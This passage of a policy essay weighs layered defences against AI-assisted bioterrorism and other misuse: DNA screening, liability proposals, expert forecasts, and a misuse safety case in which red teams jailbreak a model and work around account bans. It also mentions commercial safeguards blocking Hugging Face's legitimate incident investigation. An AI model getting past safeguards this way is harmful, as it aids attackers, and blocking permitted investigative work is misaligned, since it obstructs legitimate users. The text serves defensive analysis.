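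Despite this objection, it still helps if the layers fail in different ways. An adversary has to find a case that beats every layer, which takes longer when the layers don't share a weakness. Many abusers won't search at all. The search is also much harder when failed attempts have consequences. Someone can try a request on a chatbot again and again, but someone who places a suspicious DNA order gives the supplier a name and a delivery address. Under the new US policy, the screener would report the order to the authorities, so that person may not get many more tries.

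Defenders should therefore follow Dung and Mai's advice when choosing layers, and give extra weight to layers that set attackers back each time an attempt fails. They shouldn't use an average correlation to predict how well the layers will work against a state or another patient, well-funded group. It's safer to assume that such an attacker will find any weakness the layers share, and to ask which layers would still work afterwards.

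Defenders can also connect layers so that a success in one helps the others. If a DNA supplier's report led an AI provider to review the customer's account, the provider might catch someone its own systems had missed. The two layers would no longer be independent, but they would catch more abusers than they do separately. The provider should still examine its own evidence before banning anyone, or a supplier's mistake would also get an innocent scientist banned from the AI service.

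## How can the remaining risk be estimated and effort divided?

A defender who knows the layers' miss rates and how much they overlap can estimate what share of attempts will get past all of them. To turn that share into an estimate of harm, the defender also needs to know how many people will try and how much damage a success would do:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

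Layers can lower any of these numbers. DNA synthesis screening lowers the chance of success, and a vaccine stockpile lowers the damage. Both may also lower the number of attempts, because people are less likely to try something they expect to fail.

### A safety case for misuse safeguards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind says it aims to justify deploying its models with safety cases showing that the risk of misuse is tolerably low. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

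Experts write a set of harmful requests like those a novice would make. A red team then tries to get useful answers from the model, and the developer records how many requests each tester gets answered and how long it takes. The testers should be better at getting answers than real novices, so that the developer doesn't underestimate the risk.

Bans would interrupt the testing, so instead of banning testers, the developer tells them when they would have lost their accounts and adds time to their totals. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't try.

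The remaining risk also depends on how quickly a developer fixes jailbreaks. The hypothetical developer retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, so an abuser can't rely on one for long. Without these fixes, a universal jailbreak found within hours could keep working throughout a months-long project.

Suppose a novice with an unprotected model would have a 5% chance of success after 30 days of work. If getting past the safeguards takes another 20 days and replacing banned accounts takes ten, the novice reaches that 5% only on day 60. Someone who gives up after 45 days never gets that far. Clymer and colleagues write this as:

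p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

p_pre is the chance of success after a given time with the unprotected model, and p_post is the chance after the same time with the protected model. The novice makes Q requests a day with the unprotected model, so r requests take r/Q days. E(r) is the extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards, including time lost to bans. In the example, r/Q and E(r) are both 30 days.

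The developer estimates the chance that an attempt succeeds, averaged over how long different people would keep trying, and multiplies it by the number of attempts and the damage per success. It does this for a world without the model and for a world with the protected model. The difference is the risk the model adds, and the developer releases the model only if that risk is below a limit chosen in advance.

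For example, suppose ten people a year each attempt an attack that would kill 1,000 people if it succeeded. If 1% of attempts would succeed without the model and 1.5% with the protected model, the expected deaths are 100 and 150 a year, so the model adds 50.

Most of the inputs are guesses:

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| Damage per success | Expert judgement |
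| How long people keep trying | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success without the model | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success with the unprotected model | Expert judgement, informed by tests of what the model can do |
| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Red team's results, extrapolated |
| Time lost to bans | A separate test, adjusted by experts |

The estimated number of attempts could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which would make the estimate of harm wrong by the same factor, however carefully the red team worked. Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally better than none.

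They also simulated the release of a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeated all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because novices need a long time to complete an attack. A developer that can repair its safeguards or restrict access within a month would therefore be fast enough. Both periods are illustrative, and the simulation assumes that a public jailbreak doesn't attract more abusers, which seems optimistic.

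The method doesn't suit harms that need few requests or little time. Grok's users could get a sexualised picture of someone with one request, so repairing the safeguards a month later would not have helped the people in the pictures. Clymer and colleagues leave fast harms as an open question.

They also omit outside layers from the example, but explain that these would lower the chance of success or the damage. In the calculation above, an outside layer that halved every attempt's chance of success would cut expected deaths from 150 to 75. Perfect model-level safeguards would cut them only to 100, because people could still carry out the attacks that don't depend on the model. A developer that looks only at the risk its own model adds would count 25 deaths prevented by the outside layer instead of 75.

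### What experts expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. The institute asked them how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert gave these answers:

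| Scenario | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, with two protective measures | 0.4% |

The first protective measure combines safeguards against jailbreaks with a requirement to keep the weights of the most capable models private. The second is a legal requirement in major economies for DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Together, they lowered the estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. The 1.5% estimate is for a different scenario, so it isn't the right starting point for measuring their effect.

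Neither measure exists in the form the experts were asked to imagine. Developers keep publishing the weights of models that are months behind the best, and the new US screening policy doesn't cover private buyers. If the experts are right, today's partial versions remove less of the risk, but we can't determine how much less from the survey.

Most of the experts didn't expect AI to reach one of these milestones, matching the virologists, until after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

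Parry, Williams and colleagues found the opposite error in a later study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* They asked 77 forecasters to predict the result of a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site, which gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. Some novices had only the internet, while others also had AI models from mid-2025, including some models with their biological safeguards removed.

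The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Superforecasters came closest, and the virologists did worst, predicting 30% and 40%. Knowing how to do laboratory work apparently didn't help them judge how well beginners would do it. Today's models are much more capable than those in the trial, so the result is weak evidence of how much AI would help a novice now.

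After seeing the results, 65 forecasters again estimated the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Unlike the 2025 question, this one also covered laboratory accidents and outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage.

The medians don't show how widely the forecasters disagreed. In the first round, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Waiting won't settle the disagreement, because a forecaster who says 0.3% and one who says 1.5% both expect 2028 to pass without such an epidemic, and neither will be proved wrong if it does.

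Surveys like these are good evidence that informed people think DNA synthesis screening and model safeguards would help a lot, but they don't measure how much the layers actually help. They can also show which assumptions people disagree about, and researchers can test some of those, as Active Site did.

### Deciding with uncertain numbers

Estimating risk in explicit steps makes disagreements easier to find. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) divides the risk of an epidemic started by an individual or very small group into six factors, including the number of people with relevant training, the share who would try in a given year, and the number of deaths if an epidemic took off. Its estimate combines case studies, interviews and forecasts.

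Righetti estimated the effect of AI that enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped them plan an attack. Without new protections, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1% (90% range 0.15% to 13%), adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Eleven reviewers gave lower median estimates, with the chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

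A defender can make some decisions despite that uncertainty. Righetti values the added deaths at about $100 billion a year, using a standard US government figure for a life saved. A layer that removed a tenth of this risk would be worth $10 billion a year, or $100 million if the risk is a hundredth of the estimate. A screening rule that cost $50 million a year would be worthwhile in both cases, but one that cost $5 billion a year would be worthwhile only in the first.

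When a full estimate is impractical, governments can set thresholds in advance. RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* describes a workshop whose participants recommended "if–then" rules based on specific, measurable signs of danger. For instance, if a model helped many more novices complete the Active Site tasks in a trial, a government could bring forward screening of private DNA orders without first agreeing on the yearly chance of an epidemic.

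### Comparing the next layer

A new layer's miss rate is a poor guide to its value, because the existing layers may already catch most of what it catches. Suppose existing layers miss 100 harmful attempts a year, and a defender can add one of two new layers. These figures are invented:

| | Second classifier | New outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all harmful attempts it would catch | 90% | 50% |
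| New cases caught each year | 20 | 50 |
| Running cost each year | $1 million | $4 million |
| Legitimate users wrongly stopped each year | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Time before it works | One month | One year |

The classifier costs less to run, at $50,000 per new case compared with $80,000 for the outside check. But if each mistake costs a legitimate user $400 in lost time and work, the total cost per new case is $150,000 for the classifier and $88,000 for the outside check. The classifier catches more in the first year because it starts sooner, but the outside check overtakes it after about 19 months. A defender who expects an open-weight model with the same dangerous ability in six months might reasonably start with the classifier, provided this doesn't delay the outside check.

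These cases should also be weighted by the harm they would cause. Catching one serious weapons project may matter more than catching 1,000 minor frauds. Both options prevent less harm if the people they stop can switch to another supplier.

With fairly little effort, an AI provider can measure how much misuse a new detector catches that the old ones miss. It runs the new detector alongside the old ones for a few weeks without letting it block anyone, and reviewers check the cases that only the new detector flagged. This method can't compare an account ban with a DNA supplier's check, because no one sees both sets of cases, so defenders have to rely on judgement.

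In *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use in Biology*, Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) rated options for reducing AI-enabled biological threats on their projected feasibility and impact, then chose seven priorities. These range from removing dangerous knowledge from models to enforcing existing controls on materials and equipment. This is a good way to make a shortlist, but two highly rated options may still stop the same people.

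Without a deliberate comparison, effort tends to go where defenders already have tools. Edward You, a former FBI agent, helped shape the 2010 US guidance on DNA screening. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), he writes that the guidance's drafters had to address both what people were ordering and what they intended to do with it. They built lists and screens for the first question, where they had more expertise, and did much less about the second. Sixteen years later, researchers can test screening software in detail but still know little about how well suppliers judge their customers.

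### Arguments against adding layers

False alarms can add up across layers. If five layers each wrongly stop 2% of legitimate users and their mistakes are unrelated, almost 10% of legitimate users are stopped by at least one layer. If the layers all stop the same people, the total is still 2%. Defenders therefore want layers that miss different abusers but wrongly stop the same legitimate users, which is hard to arrange.

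More layers can also make people careless. An employee at a DNA supplier might approve a doubtful order, assuming that an AI provider has already vetted the customer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) similarly argues that the government's piecemeal fixes to US biosecurity create an "illusion of progress". Dozens of agencies share responsibility, and none has the main job of detecting and preventing biological threats to the country. The federation wants a single agency to take charge. That would make it clearer who has to fill a gap, but anything that agency misses could then affect every layer it oversees.

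Layers can also interfere with each other. For example, commercial models' safeguards blocked Hugging Face's requests while it was investigating the July break-in. Such conflicts become harder to foresee as the number of layers grows.

Money and staff time spent on a new layer also can't go to improving an old one. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the strongest safeguard did far better on its own than the six weaker ones combined, at least against one kind of attack.

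Some layers also hinder useful research. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND report that recommends nine mutually reinforcing measures, including protection for biological tools and datasets that also contribute to medical advances. Restricting public access to them could slow science. Steph Guerra, the report's lead author, suggests tiered access, which would still let legitimate scientists use the data most open to misuse. This would preserve much of the benefit, but someone would have to decide who counts as legitimate.

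These objections are strongest against a layer that mostly catches what other layers already catch. If a defender can't describe what a new layer would catch that the others miss, the money is probably better spent elsewhere.

### Who decides and who pays

No one is in charge of the whole set of layers, and the people who decide on a layer often aren't the ones who pay for it:

| Layer | Who decides | Who pays |
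|---|---|---|
| Rate limits and account-level detection | AI provider | AI provider, and legitimate users through delays and mistaken bans |
| Watermarking | AI provider, within EU and Californian law | AI provider, and platforms that check for marks |
| DNA synthesis screening | Supplier, and the US government for buyers it funds | Supplier and its customers |
| Software patching | Maintainers, then whoever runs the software | The same people, some of them volunteers |
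| Payment checks | Banks and their regulators | Banks and their customers |
| Removal of sexual deepfakes | Platforms, within the law | Platforms, charities, and victims through their own time |
| Incident response | AI provider, victim and authorities | Each for its own part |
| Disease monitoring and vaccine stockpiles | Governments | Taxpayers |

A company may underinvest in a layer because most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a service that warns of new attacks costs $5 million a year, saves ten AI companies $1 million each, and saves the public $50 million. No company would pay for the service alone, although all ten would gain by splitting the bill. Each would gain even more if the other nine paid, so the companies may never reach an agreement.

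Competition makes this worse when a protection annoys customers. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, AI companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments can respond, but have often stopped short of restricting commercially valuable models. Companies have some reasons to spend more, such as protecting their reputation and avoiding lawsuits and stricter laws, but these reasons are weaker for harms that nobody can trace to a particular model.

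### Proposals for sharing the burden

Making a company pay for the damage is one way to change its incentives. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make developers of the most powerful AI models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Victims wouldn't have to prove negligence. Developers would have a financial reason to support any layer of defense that reduced this risk, including layers run by others.

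Liability has limits, because no company could pay for a pandemic. Righetti's central assumption is that a deliberate epidemic would kill 2.5 million people if it took off, which comes to about $22 trillion at the same value per life. A company that would go bankrupt long before paying that much has too little incentive to prevent the worst outcomes. Proving that a particular model contributed would also be hard, especially if the attacker had run it privately.

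*Deterrence by Resilience*, an August 2026 report from Harvard's Belfer Center, proposes combining binding safety requirements with rewards such as tax credits, preference in government purchasing and legal safe harbours, which limit the liability of organisations that take specified precautions. Safe harbours give companies a clear reason to take those precautions, but less reason to do more. Strict liability has the opposite problem, because a careful company can still lose everything.

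Anthropic (2026) disagrees with using safe harbours in this way. In its June policy framework, it says that complying with federal AI rules shouldn't protect a developer from liability under state law. It does want a much narrower exception that would give legal protection to companies that share information about threats with each other and the government.

Under the framework, developers of the most capable models would have to test them for catastrophic risks, publish the results, report serious incidents and allow independent evaluation. Governments, industry and civil society would build resilience together because, according to Anthropic, no one can do this alone. Its proposals include mandatory DNA synthesis screening, binding schedules for patching critical infrastructure, and enough public funding to handle 10 to 100 times as many vulnerability reports as today.

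These are sensible priorities, but taxpayers, DNA suppliers and infrastructure operators would pay most of the cost of the resilience measures. Anthropic doesn't propose charging AI developers to help fund these measures, even though its models have added thousands of reports to the backlog. A fee based on AI revenue could pay open-source maintainers to fix flaws. It would miss foreign developers who publish free models, so it couldn't cover the whole cost fairly, but it would be fairer than leaving the work to volunteers.

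The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) also calls on governments at all levels to invest alongside industry and international partners. It argues that companies' own safeguards won't be enough, partly because of open models. The Belfer Center proposes a trust fund for detecting biological threats early, with money guaranteed for several years. The guarantee matters because disease monitoring is useful only if it is already running when an outbreak starts, and governments are tempted to cut it in years without outbreaks.

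The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act would extend DNA synthesis screening to private buyers. It would also require the White House to identify gaps in biosecurity oversight and plan how to consolidate it. Until Congress passes a law like this, no one in the US will be clearly responsible for noticing that a layer of protection is missing.
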